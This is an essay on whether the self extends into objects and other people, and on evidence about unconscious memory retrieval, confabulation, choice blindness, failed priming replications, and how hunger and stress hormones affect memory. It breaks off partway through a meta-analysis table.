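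In another study, the same team showed five patients all of their SenseCam pictures and also a shorter set that the patient's partner had chosen and narrated. Three of the five preferred the full set. One woman was a little annoyed by the shorter one because her partner had picked out what mattered to him. Heersmink takes this to show that people need control over such a record for it to support their own story, which seems right. But the woman's annoyance also suggests that she already had a story of her own, which the pictures could fit well or badly.

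Heersmink admits that in these studies the pictures seem to have acted as cues to memories still in the patients' brains. He argues that if someone can't retrieve a memory without a certain cue, the cue is part of her memory system. This is a version of the disputed inference from depending on something to being partly made of it. For patients whose own memories have gone, he makes the bolder claim that a lifelog can literally *be* their memory of their lives, as the notebook is Otto's memory for facts. I don't find this convincing. A woman who sees a photograph of herself at a party she has wholly forgotten learns that she was there, which a stranger could have told her. She can't recall the scene, as R.B. could with his childhood, even though his memories didn't feel like his own. A lifelog might replace her knowledge of the facts of her life, but it would not restore her memory of living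 it.

Knowing the facts may be enough for a life story, however, since most people's stories include things that only their parents remember. If the self is the story, Heersmink's conclusion is quite plausible. Heersmink's later survey, *Varieties of the extended self*, distinguishes the notion of a person, which is about what someone is, from that of a narrative self, which is about who she is. A woman's story can be spread over a diary, a mug and a husband without any of them being part of her.

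### Gertler's narrower self

Objectors differ over which premise of the argument about Otto they reject. The American philosopher Brie Gertler rejects the first. In *The Narrow Mind*, she agrees that the notebook and Otto's stored beliefs have the same status, but concludes that neither belongs to the self, which contains only occurrent states. Clark and Chalmers thought nobody would want to accept this consequence.

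She imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and that they share one notebook and trust each other's entries completely. If the entries are Otto's beliefs, they are Ingo's too, so the brothers' minds overlap. Otto also has no better access to these beliefs than Ingo has, though we normally think that people know their own minds in a way nobody else can. In another of her cases, a demon puts beliefs directly into the head of a woman named Elsa. His influence is constant and effortless, and she can't help accepting what he gives her. She may even have agreed to the arrangement. By the 1998 conditions, the demon seems to be part of her mind, but if Elsa suspects that something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she is surely right.

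The demon example does suggest that the four conditions are too weak. The shared notebook worries me less. Two selves could share a part and still be two selves, just as two semi-detached houses share a wall. And if we accept that some of Otto's beliefs are on paper, it is not surprising that someone else can read them as easily as he can.

Gertler also has to explain how a self that contains only occurrent states can last. She suggests that someone's conscious states belong together because one lasting organism produces them, though the organism is not part of the self. Similarly, cars from one factory belong together because the same factory made them, though the factory isn't a car. Her account explains what links Monday's thoughts to Tuesday's, but it implies that only the organism, and no part of the self, exists during dreamless sleep. Gertler concludes in the published version of the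 argument, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), that the mind is much narrower than we ordinarily believe. It seems easier to believe that Otto and Ingo share a few beliefs than to accept this conclusion.

### Having a belief and consisting of it

Other critics accept that the mind can extend but deny that the person extends with it. Olson argues in *The Extended Self* that an extended mind implies an extended person only if thinking beings are bundles of mental states. If Otto were such a bundle, his beliefs would be parts of him, and so would whatever made up those beliefs. But most philosophers think that a person has beliefs rather than consists of them. A woman can be in debt partly because of a record in a bank's computer, but the record isn't part of her.

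Robert Wilson, who thinks that mental states often extend into the world, takes the same position. On his view, a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France can depend on things outside her even though she herself ends at her skin. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the extended self, because it accepts everything Clark and Chalmers argued for at length and rejects only the step from an extended mind to an extended self, which they took in a few sentences.

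Heersmink replies that critics like Wilson show only that the subject of *experience* doesn't extend, and that neither he nor Clark and Chalmers claimed otherwise. But Clark and Chalmers described "Otto himself" as an extended system, and the objection concerns whatever has Otto's beliefs, conscious or not.

Olson adds that if the notebook were part of Otto, Otto would not be a biological organism. Heersmink answers that this will trouble only animalists, and that he assumes, as most philosophers of personal identity do, that psychology is what matters. His answer is fair on the point about organisms, but it doesn't help with the point about bundles, since someone can, like Parfit, reject animalism and still think that people have beliefs rather than consist of them.

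The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker rejected the view that the self extends into objects such as notebooks. She held that a person is not identical to her body but is constituted by it, roughly as a banknote is constituted by a piece of paper. A person lasts as long as she has a first-person perspective, and could in principle come to have an entirely artificial body. In *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, Baker (2009) accuses Clark and Chalmers of offering a false choice between a self limited to its conscious states and one that extends into the world. She allows that the material that carries Otto's thoughts may include his notebook. But she argues that what carries a thought is a poor guide to whose thought it is or where that person ends, just as a road sign warning of a bend has the same message whatever metal it is made of.

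Baker's main worry is that extended persons would be "temporary hybrids". Otto would be an organism with a notebook in the morning, an organism alone in the shower, and an organism with a photograph album in the evening, and it is unclear what would make these one person. Heersmink replies that objects often give a life more continuity than the brain does, as with the mug its owner had kept for nearly twenty years. A husband or wife may be there for longer. Heersmink is right that such things can be very stable, and in any case a person can survive gaining and losing parts. But a stable thing near someone is not obviously part of her. The natural answer to Baker's question about what holds the hybrid together is that the notebook, the album and the mug all belong to the same human being, who existed before acquiring them.

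Baker's boundary also raises a difficulty. She counts a device as part of someone's body only if it works together with the other parts and is permanently in or on the body. A cochlear implant, which restores hearing, can qualify, but a computer across the room can't. Heersmink describes Jim Ewing, an amputee whose surgeons linked pairs of muscles in what was left of his leg so that he could feel the position of a bionic one. Ewing went rock climbing with the bionic leg and said "The robot became part of me". By Baker's rule, such a leg is never part of someone's body if he takes it off at bedtime, which is hard to accept if it moves and feels like his own while he is wearing it.

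### Two Ottos

Another doubt is whether the belief recorded in Otto's notebook is Otto's. It goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but gives perfect replies to questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough for understanding. One well-known answer is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, though the man doesn't. Kengo Miyazono argues that anyone who favors this answer should likewise say that the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street belongs to the system of Otto and his notebook, and nobody has shown that this system is Otto.

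Milojevic agrees that this needs showing, and appeals to Parfit's psychological criterion, because the system that uses the notebook today is psychologically continuous with the man who had not yet bought one. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, points out that the criterion also requires that nobody else be continuous with the earlier Otto. But the forgetful human being who reads the notebook with his eyes seems to be continuous with him too. A system made of an organism and a notebook can't exist unless the organism does, so there will always be two candidates for being the earlier person.

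Harris makes the same objection to Heersmink, who concedes that someone cut off from all her belongings and friends would still have a "core self" with a thinner story. Harris thinks any plausible narrative account must exclude branching. The core self and the larger self would both continue the earlier person's story, so on such an account the larger self could not be her.

The argument is ingenious, but I think it proves too much. Harris acknowledges in a footnote that if there are two candidates, the criterion rules out both, so the forgetful man isn't the earlier Otto either. Otto would then have stopped existing when he took up a notebook. The same reasoning would apply to a deaf woman who gets a cochlear implant, since the rest of her is still there and continuous with who she was. It would be very strange if she could not survive getting an implant, or have it as a part. A defender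 of the extended self can say that the forgetful organism is now a part of Otto and not a rival to him, just as everything but a man's left hand is a part of the man. This brings back Olson's puzzle about thinkers inside thinkers, which he raised about brains and animals, but other views have that puzzle too.

Harris has a different reply to the view that Otto is whichever candidate most closely continues the earlier man. The earlier Otto had a failing memory. The forgetful man still has one, while the system that includes the notebook has suddenly acquired an excellent one, so the forgetful man is arguably the closer match. Harris admits that this isn't decisive, because continuity in what someone remembers may matter more than continuity in how well he remembers. The objection from bundles is stronger than either of these arguments because it doesn't depend on how many Ottos there are.

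Clark and Chalmers thought the question mattered in practice, because interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Dennett wrote that taking Alzheimer's patients out of the homes they have arranged for themselves is "literally separating them from large parts of their minds". Harris denies that the move dismantles the patient's self. But he agrees with Parfit that identity may not be what people have reason to care about, and he thinks the move may be just as worrying as if it did dismantle the self.

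## How much remembering and interpreting happens outside awareness

Clark and Chalmers relied twice on the claim that much of our thinking and believing happens outside awareness, and the whole-mind view depends on it. Experiments can test part of this claim. The evidence is good for memory, weaker for how people explain their own choices, and weakest for hidden influences on behaviour, where some famous findings have held up badly.

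### From a cue to a memory

Suppose the woman at the party sees a man she knows and tries to remember where they last met. On the standard account, that meeting activated many parts of her cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, some of them responding to his face and others to the café where they sat. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, recorded which parts were active together. This record is more like an index than a copy of the scene. His face is a cue that reactivates some of the record, and links between cells in the hippocampus bring back the rest, which neuroscientists call pattern completion. The hippocampus then acts on the wider cortex through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and restores something like the original activity, including the part that responded to the café. Neuroscientists call this last step reinstatement, and after it she remembers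 the café.

The best evidence for this sequence comes from people with severe epilepsy who volunteer for memory tests while they have electrodes in their brains, which surgeons implant to find out where the seizures start. Treder, Charest and colleagues (2021), in *The hippocampus as the switchboard between perception and memory*, tested eleven such patients and also recorded from the scalps of twenty healthy volunteers. Everyone saw pairs of pictures, one of an object and one of a scene. Later they saw one picture from a pair and said whether they remembered the other.

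The researchers had trained a program to tell, from activity outside the hippocampus, whether a patient was looking at an object or a scene. For about half a second after the cue appeared, this activity matched the picture on the screen. If the patient remembered the missing picture, the activity then switched to match that one, most clearly between 720 and 900 milliseconds after the cue. If the patient had forgotten it, the activity did not switch. High-frequency activity in the hippocampus started to differ between remembered and forgotten pictures at about 500 milliseconds, roughly when the switch began. In the healthy volunteers, the difference between remembering and forgetting spread from the region around the hippocampus to the back of the brain and finally to the front, where it lasted until about a second and a half after the cue. The volunteers took 1.6 seconds on average to say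 that they remembered.

In *Recollection in the human hippocampal-entorhinal cell circuitry* (2019), Staresina, Reber and colleagues recorded single nerve cells in sixteen patients. The patients saw photographs of buildings and landscapes, each with one of two objects on top, such as raspberries or a scorpion. Then they saw the photographs alone and had to say which object had been there. When they got it right, cells in the hippocampus kept firing from about 500 to 1,500 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. When they only had to recognize a photograph, the firing died down after about half a second. From the cells in the entorhinal cortex, the researchers could tell somewhat better than chance which object a patient was remembering. These cells tended to fire within 30 milliseconds after cells in the hippocampus did. The standard account predicts this order, but as Staresina and colleagues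 note, only an intervention could show that the hippocampal firing caused the entorhinal firing.

The hippocampus may matter less for older memories. *An Enduring Role for Hippocampal Pattern Completion*, a brain-imaging study, found signs of pattern completion a day after people learned something, but also some reinstatement without those signs. The woman has known her colleague's name for years, and H.M. could still tell his childhood stories after losing most of his hippocampus, so her brain may not find a name quite the way it finds a café.

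### Bursts of activity before people speak

A name can come to mind without a cue, and researchers have studied something close to this by asking people to recall whatever they can. Norman, Yeagle and colleagues (*Hippocampal sharp-wave ripples linked to visual episodic recollection in humans*, 2019) showed pictures to epilepsy patients and later asked them to describe, while blindfolded, the ones they remembered. The researchers counted ripples, very short bursts in which many cells in the hippocampus fire together. According to Science News' *Seconds before a memory pops*, ripples became more frequent one to two seconds before a patient began to describe a picture. Visual areas of the cortex also became active again in ways that matched what the patient was about to describe.

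In *Hippocampal ripples signal contextually-mediated episodic recall*, Sakon and Kahana (2021) found the same rise in ripples just before recall in a larger group of 219 patients. It was strongest before people recalled things that were related in meaning or that they had met close together in time. In July 2026 Kerrén, Michelmann and Doeller described a possible next step in *Hippocampal ripples initiate cortical dimensionality expansion for memory retrieval*. Twelve patients learned to link nouns with colours or scenes. When they later remembered the link, ripples were more frequent 800 to 1,400 milliseconds after the noun appeared. Some 470 to 840 milliseconds after a ripple, activity in the cortex began to vary in more independent ways, and the more it did so, the faster patients tended to answer. The researchers think the cortex is unpacking a compressed record.

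However, a ripple does not automatically trigger a memory. In Kerrén and colleagues' experiment, patients had 0.24 ripples a second when they remembered and 0.19 when they did not, and about a fifth of all trials had no ripple. The patients are also seriously ill and taking strong drugs, and some have a damaged hippocampus, as the review *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* warns.

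The recordings show that activity specific to a memory starts before the person reports it, but they don't show how long before she is aware of it. The researchers timed the ripples against the start of speech, which came one or two seconds later. Someone who has just remembered a picture of the Eiffel Tower needs a moment to begin describing it, so she may have become aware of it at any point in that interval. The patients were also deliberately trying to remember, and part of the search may have been dimly conscious.

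There is simpler evidence that people are unaware of the search. The psychologist George Miller observed that if you ask someone her mother's maiden name, she answers at once, but if you ask how she came up with it, she can only say that it just came to her. (Her inability to feel her ripples would prove nothing, since nobody can feel their nerve cells working, even during plainly conscious thoughts.) Some researchers go further and argue that a whole act of remembering can be unconscious. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* cites evidence that people can form and retrieve associations without being aware of doing either, and that this too depends on the hippocampus. The traditional view is that this kind of memory requires consciousness, and the question is still open.

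### Memories as reconstructions

Remembering seems to run in the opposite direction to seeing, so "reinstatement" is probably not like playing back a recording. *Evidence that neural information flow is reversed* (Linde-Domingo, Treder and colleagues, 2019) compared how quickly people could judge an object's simple visual features and what kind of thing it was. People looking at the object were faster to judge its visual features, while people remembering it were faster to judge what kind of thing it was. Recordings from their scalps showed the same reversal. So when the woman pictures her colleague's office door, she probably has the idea of an office door before she has its colour. *Reconstructing Spatiotemporal Trajectories of Visual Object Memories in the Human Brain*, which combined scalp recordings with brain imaging, also found that the gist came back before the detail.

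General knowledge probably fills the gaps in such a memory. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer model in which a simulated hippocampus replays particular experiences and another network learns from the replays how to recreate them. The model stores the unusual parts of an experience in detail and leaves the predictable parts to the network. This saves space, but the network's predictions can replace what happened. The model reproduces a human error called boundary extension, in which people remember a photograph as showing more of the scene than it did. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a newer model that does something similar with 500 short stories. Its versions of the stories move closer to the originals as it learns, but distortions remain.

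These models show only that a brain could work this way, but they fit how people remember. The person in Schechtman's example, who remembered an absent colleague as being at a meeting, could not have told from the memory itself which part she had supplied. She was aware of the remembered scene but not of the beliefs that had helped to produce it.

### The reasons people give

As with remembering, people can be aware of a judgement or choice without knowing how they reached it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Someone asked why she likes a man or took a job will readily answer, but Nisbett and Wilson thought that she usually does so by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. She will often be right because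 the plausible cause is often the real one, not because she has observed it.

Much of their evidence came from older experiments. In one, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before they got an electric shock but not when they saw snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. The explanation was that they had inferred they were less afraid of snakes than they had thought, yet the fear they reported had not changed. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

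The second result is more telling. Finding no difference in how frightened people say they are may only mean that the rating scale is too crude. But the essay writers had told the experimenters their earlier opinions, and that record contradicted their later account. Something had changed their opinions, and they didn't even know that their opinions had changed.

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by its quality. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that this may not show that shoppers were ignorant of their own reasons, because position may not have been a reason at all. A shopper who goes from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last will end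 up with the one on the right. She would then be correct to say that she had judged by quality and not by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that a psychological cause of someone's decision differs from her deciding, and that only her deciding is a proper target for introspection. The shopper could be a good judge of her own deciding while being ignorant of its psychological causes.

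### Defending a choice one did not make

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall wanted a test in which the experimenters would know that a particular person's explanation was wrong. They and two colleagues describe it in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

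People noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 occasions, or 13%. Counting those who later said they had noticed something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to detection. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Most people explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found them as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some were certainly false because they mentioned something that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might say that he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fit the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said that he had chosen her because she smiled. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a false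 account without realizing that it is false. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but nobody was extending.

Other researchers have repeated the result, but detection rates vary a good deal. In Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. Three quarters of participants had noticed at least one by the end, so a low rate per swap does not mean that most people are fooled throughout. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which altered people's ratings instead of swapping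 their choices, participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people also detect some swaps without saying so.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found something like the reverse. People who got the face they wanted through the wrong movement often rejected it, and did so very confidently. They seem to have judged their choice partly by how their hand had moved.

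The experiments by Johansson and colleagues show that people can explain a choice confidently and in detail without reporting the reasons that moved them. This gives some support to Carruthers's view that we learn what we think by interpreting ourselves, but only for cases in which people have forgotten their reasons or never had clear ones. Johansson and colleagues also mention a more radical reading, that if explanations of real and false choices look the same, perhaps all of them are invented, and the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks some are truthful. That goes too far, because the experimenters deceived people about which face they had chosen, and it is reasonable to assume that the photograph in your hand is the one you picked. The choices also mattered little, and hardly anyone has settled reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another.

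### The patient who needed to stretch

Some striking confabulations come from split-brain patients. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, so a word flashed to the left of where a patient is looking reaches only the right half, while the left half usually controls speech.

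If the experimenter flashes a picture in this way, the patient typically says that he saw nothing. But when he has to point to something related, his left hand, which the right half controls, picks out the correct item. He can't say how the item and the picture are connected. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues later studied a patient whose right half could read simple commands. *A little history goes a long way* reports that when they flashed "stand up", the patient stood. When the experimenter asked why, he said "Oh, I needed to stretch." The part of his brain that produced the answer had no information about the command. He gave such explanations routinely and did not seem puzzled by his own behaviour.

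Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which uses whatever evidence is available to make sense of what the person does. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* adds that the interpreter needs inference as well as language, and places it in certain areas of the left frontal lobe and deeper structures nearby. If healthy people have one too, it is at work when someone defends a face that he did not choose. But this is an extrapolation, because a healthy person's speech areas normally receive the relevant information, so the interpreter should usually get things right.

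It's also unclear whether the patient stood up unconsciously. The action was unconscious from the point of view of the half that spoke, but the right half read a word and acted on it, and may have been conscious of doing so. The American neuroscientist Roger Sperry thought that these patients have two separate streams of consciousness. Others deny this, partly because the patients behave in most ways like one person, and *A little history goes a long way* treats it as unresolved whether Sperry's view is true of all of them. There are few such patients, and *Split-Brain* points out that surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some and the smaller connections as well in others. If Sperry is right, the interpreter shows how someone explains actions that came from a consciousness he has no access to, rather than from his own unconscious mind. On Dainton's theory there would then be two subjects.

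### Influences that may not exist

A much bolder claim became popular in the 1990s, that things people barely notice can steer what they do. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* lists findings that people walked more slowly after dealing with words that suggest old age, and tried harder at a task after being exposed to words about achievement. Psychologists call this behavioural or social priming. If such influences are common, much of what a person does in a day has little to do with what she believes or wants.

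In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues carefully repeated the walking study, timing people with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found that the words about old age made no difference. In a follow-up, the words did slow people down, but only when the experimenter expected them to. The finding about hand-washing and moral judgement also failed to replicate. Defenders reply that such effects depend on the setting and the participants, so a failed replication proves little. They may be right, but an influence that appears only in conditions nobody can specify in advance can hardly be the constant hidden influence that made the findings famous.

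Stafford (2014) argues in *The perspectival shift* that the conclusions would not have followed even if the results had been sound. Researchers compare the averages of two groups, find a difference, and write as if the factor that produced it had been each person's reason for acting. Suppose the old-age words really did make people take a second longer to reach the lift. A participant who says she was walking there to go home would still be right about why she walked. The words would explain only a slight difference in pace, which nobody could have noticed in her case alone.

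Other criticisms concern how researchers decide that someone was unaware. Newell and Shanks argued in their 2014 review that a test of awareness has to cover the information people actually used, come soon enough that they haven't forgotten it, and be as sensitive as the test of behaviour. Many well-known demonstrations fail one of these requirements. If a woman learns to avoid a risky deck of cards, and the experimenter asks only at the end whether she had "a strategy", a "no" doesn't show that she learned unconsciously.

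Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes a subtler error. Researchers flash words so briefly that most people should not see them, then test whether each person did. Usually a few people can see something, so the group does better than guessing, and the researchers keep only those who scored no better than chance. But some of those people saw a little and were unlucky in their guesses, and would do better on a second test (regression to the mean). These partly aware people may account for the whole effect attributed to unconscious processing.

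*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* replies that partial awareness matters only if it could produce the effect in question. This is logically correct, but researchers must then show that it couldn't. They have not agreed on how far processing without awareness extends. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* compares the field to a pendulum that has swung between crediting the unconscious with sophisticated thought and attributing most of the evidence to poor methods.

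These criticisms do not apply to the simpler effects that memory research relies on. In Abrams and Merrill's experiment with "motorcycle" and "biopsy", one word made another slightly easier to find, a much more modest effect than a word changing how someone walks.

### Ten bits a second

Another argument for a vast unconscious starts from how little use people seem to make of what reaches their senses. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

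Typing shows how the estimate works. The rate is the number of characters a person types each second multiplied by the information in each character. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But English is predictable (after "th", the next letter is very often "e"), so the average is only about one bit, which gives a rate of 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for tasks as different as typing, perceiving and memorizing. For comparison, streaming a high-definition film takes about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024).

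*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits a second counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. If the typist hits a key harder or blinks, she adds nothing to it. The sound of rain and the ache in her back add nothing either, though she may be conscious of both while she types. The figure therefore measures how fast people make choices that count towards a task, not how much they experience. It is compatible with both the view that experience is rich and the view that it is sparse.

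The gap between ten and a billion bits per second also doesn't measure how much thinking people do unconsciously. Much of the billion is repetition, since neighbouring points on a white wall send the eye nearly the same signal. Discarding repetition is not thinking, and a camera does it when it compresses a photograph. The estimate does show that a great deal of selection happens between the eye and the hand, and that people are hardly aware of any of it. Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that the parts of the brain that handle only those few bits have so many nerve cells. This may mean that much more goes on there than behaviour reveals, but so far this is only a possibility.

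### How firm the evidence is

The best-established claims are that people become aware of what they remember but not of how they retrieved it, and that they fill gaps in a memory without noticing. Recordings from inside the brain, reaction times and everyday mistakes all support these claims. It is nearly as certain that healthy people can sincerely give reasons that were not their real ones, because the experimenters in the choice-blindness studies knew what participants had really chosen.

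Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory, because nobody swaps people's choices in ordinary life and most reasons are easier to remember than why one liked a face. They also disagree about whether complicated reasoning can happen entirely without awareness, and whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. The claim that seeing certain words in passing changes how people walk has not held up, so anyone who cites similar findings as evidence about the self should first check whether they have been confirmed in large replications.

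The whole-mind view needs only the well-established part of the evidence, because its case against the embodied part view rested on how people find names and choose words, not on priming. However, the evidence about confabulation is a problem for anyone who hopes to draw the boundary of the self by asking people. A man who explains why he picked a face that he in fact rejected is mistaken about what moved him, and he could be equally confident and mistaken about which of his states are really part of him.

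## How far hormones, hunger and other bodily states change memory and judgement

Hunger, fear and a shortage of a hormone can affect the unconscious search for a memory. The clearest evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains are small enough for researchers to trace, neuron by neuron, how hunger affects the use of a memory. In humans the effects of a passing bodily state are mostly small, and the most famous finding about hunger and judgement may be due more to the way a court arranged its cases than to hunger.

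### A memory that flies use only when hungry

Flies can learn to associate an odour with sugar. Researchers give hungry flies one odour alone and then another odour with sugar. Later they let the flies choose between two arms of a T-shaped maze, each with one of the odours. Flies that are still hungry head for the odour that came with the sugar, but flies that have eaten since the training mostly don't.

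Eating can stop a fly from acting on a memory without erasing it. In *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila* (2009), Michael Krashes and colleagues traced this effect to six neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Blocking these neurons made fed flies act on the memory as if they were hungry, and stimulating them made hungry flies stop acting on it.

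Perisse, Owald and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, worked out much of what happens next. A fly stores memories of smells in a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies. Each contains about 2,000 cells, and any one smell activates only a few of them. These cells drive a set of output neurons, some of which make the fly approach a smell while others make it turn away. When sugar comes with a smell, the connections from that smell's cells to certain "turn away" neurons get weaker. That weakening is at least part of the memory. On the researchers' account, hunger then works in four steps:

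1. Hunger raises the level of a signalling molecule called dNPF, which resembles one that promotes eating in mammals.
2. The molecule quiets the dopamine neurons that Krashes and colleagues had found.
3. Those neurons normally damp the response of an inhibitory neuron, MVP2, to smells. Once they are quiet, MVP2 responds more strongly.
4. MVP2 inhibits some of the "turn away" neurons, so the fly goes towards the smell it has learned to like.

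In a fed fly, the dopamine neurons stay active, MVP2 responds weakly, and the neurons that make the fly turn away still cancel the effect of the memory.

Perisse and colleagues tested this by giving flies a gene that silences MVP2 at 33°C but not at 23°C. Hungry flies that were warmed before the test performed worse, whether they were tested 30 minutes, three hours or a day after training. The team also artificially activated MVP2 in flies that had eaten after training, and these flies went for the sugar odour although they were full. Activating MVP2 in hungry flies made no difference, presumably because hunger had already had its effect. The dopamine neurons that hold the memory back in a fed fly also carry signals about electric shocks, heat and bitter tastes, so a full stomach seems to act on the memory through a pathway for unpleasant things.

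It is unclear whether the fed fly fails to retrieve the memory or retrieves it but doesn't act on it because it isn't hungry, as a man who has just had a large lunch might walk past a bakery he remembers well. Researchers speak of the "expression" of a memory, which fits both descriptions, and a fly can't report which is right. The experiments establish only that the memory survives feeding and that a bodily condition determines whether the fly acts on it.

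Starved flies will tolerate shocks from an electrified barrier to reach food, but only if they can smell it, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues reported in November 2026 in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*. Some neurons that normally respond to shocks were less active in these flies. So hunger changed how much the shocks counted against the food, rather than simply making the flies reckless or numb.

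### Hunger signals in mice

Nobody has traced such a path so completely in mammals, but mice show a similar pattern. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught eleven mice that one tone meant food at one opening and another meant water at a different opening. After a night without food, the mice collected the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they collected it on 70% of water trials and 28% of food trials. The mice had learned both tones before the test, so the difference came from what they wanted.

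Most of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to both tones, but more strongly to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked. In five mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they liked, the researchers then artificially switched on the neurons in the hypothalamus that normally produce hunger. The mice's success on food trials rose from 22% to 65%, and their dopamine neurons responded much more to the food tone but no more to the water tone. The wiring evidently differs from the fly's, since dopamine neurons held back a food memory in the flies but strengthened the response to a food cue in the mice. In both animals, a signal of bodily need adjusts how much a learned cue affects behaviour.

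Hunger hormones also affect the hippocampus. Ghrelin, which comes mainly from the stomach, rises before meals. Wee, Mishchanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Internal-state-dependent control of feeding behavior via hippocampal ghrelin signaling*, injected it into mice that had already eaten. The mice sniffed at their food no more often than before but were much more likely to go on to eat it. Certain neurons in the hippocampus normally became active whenever a mouse investigated food, and ghrelin almost abolished this activity.

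Wee and colleagues suggest that hunger acts as a context, much as a place does, so the same food pellet means something different to a hungry mouse than to a full one. It is less clear how the hormone ghrelin produces its effect. Researchers disagree about how much of it passes from the blood into the hippocampus, and it did very little when Wee's team applied it directly to slices of hippocampus.

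*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that fasting strengthens the human brain's responses to food and to signs of food. This means that hunger changes how much food appeals to people. It doesn't show whether hunger also makes particular memories easier or harder to recall, and human research on recall has mostly been about stress.

### Cortisol and recall

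Under stress, the adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys, release adrenaline almost at once and more of the hormone cortisol over the next 15 to 60 minutes. According to Shields, Sazma and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, adrenaline influences the brain by stimulating the vagus nerve, while cortisol travels there in the blood. Cortisol crosses freely from the blood into the brain, where it binds to receptors on neurons in the hippocampus, which helps retrieve memories, the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and the prefrontal cortex, which helps organize a search through memory.

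*Acute cortisone administration impairs retrieval of long-term declarative memory in humans* (de Quervain, Roozendaal, Nitsch and colleagues, 2000) was an early demonstration that a hormone can impair recall in people. Volunteers learned a list of words and tried to recall it a day later. Those who took cortisone, which the body turns into cortisol, an hour before the test remembered fewer words. Taking it before or just after learning had no such effect. Wolf (2005) cited three human studies in which cortisol treatment impaired delayed recall. In a brain-imaging experiment on healthy men, 25 milligrams of cortisone an hour before the test greatly reduced blood flow to a part of the right medial temporal lobe close to the hippocampus.

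In *Impaired memory retrieval after psychosocial stress in healthy young men*, Kuhlmann and two colleagues (2005) tested the effect of stress itself rather than of a hormone tablet. Nineteen men gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel, a standard procedure for causing stress, and on another occasion went through a harmless version. Each time, they then tried to recall words they had learned the day before. They recalled fewer after the stress, especially emotionally charged words. Stress made no difference when the test supplied cues, and it did not affect attention or working memory.

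Shields and colleagues combined 113 studies with 6,216 participants to measure the effect of stress on memory. They used Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of stressed and unstressed people divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. A negative g means that stress made memory worse.

| When the stress came | Studies | Participants | Average effect (g) |
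|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during learning | 33 | 1,607 | −0.109 (not statistically significant) |
| After learning | 23 | 1,668 | +0.206 |
| Before or during recall | 31 | 1,410 | −0.215 |

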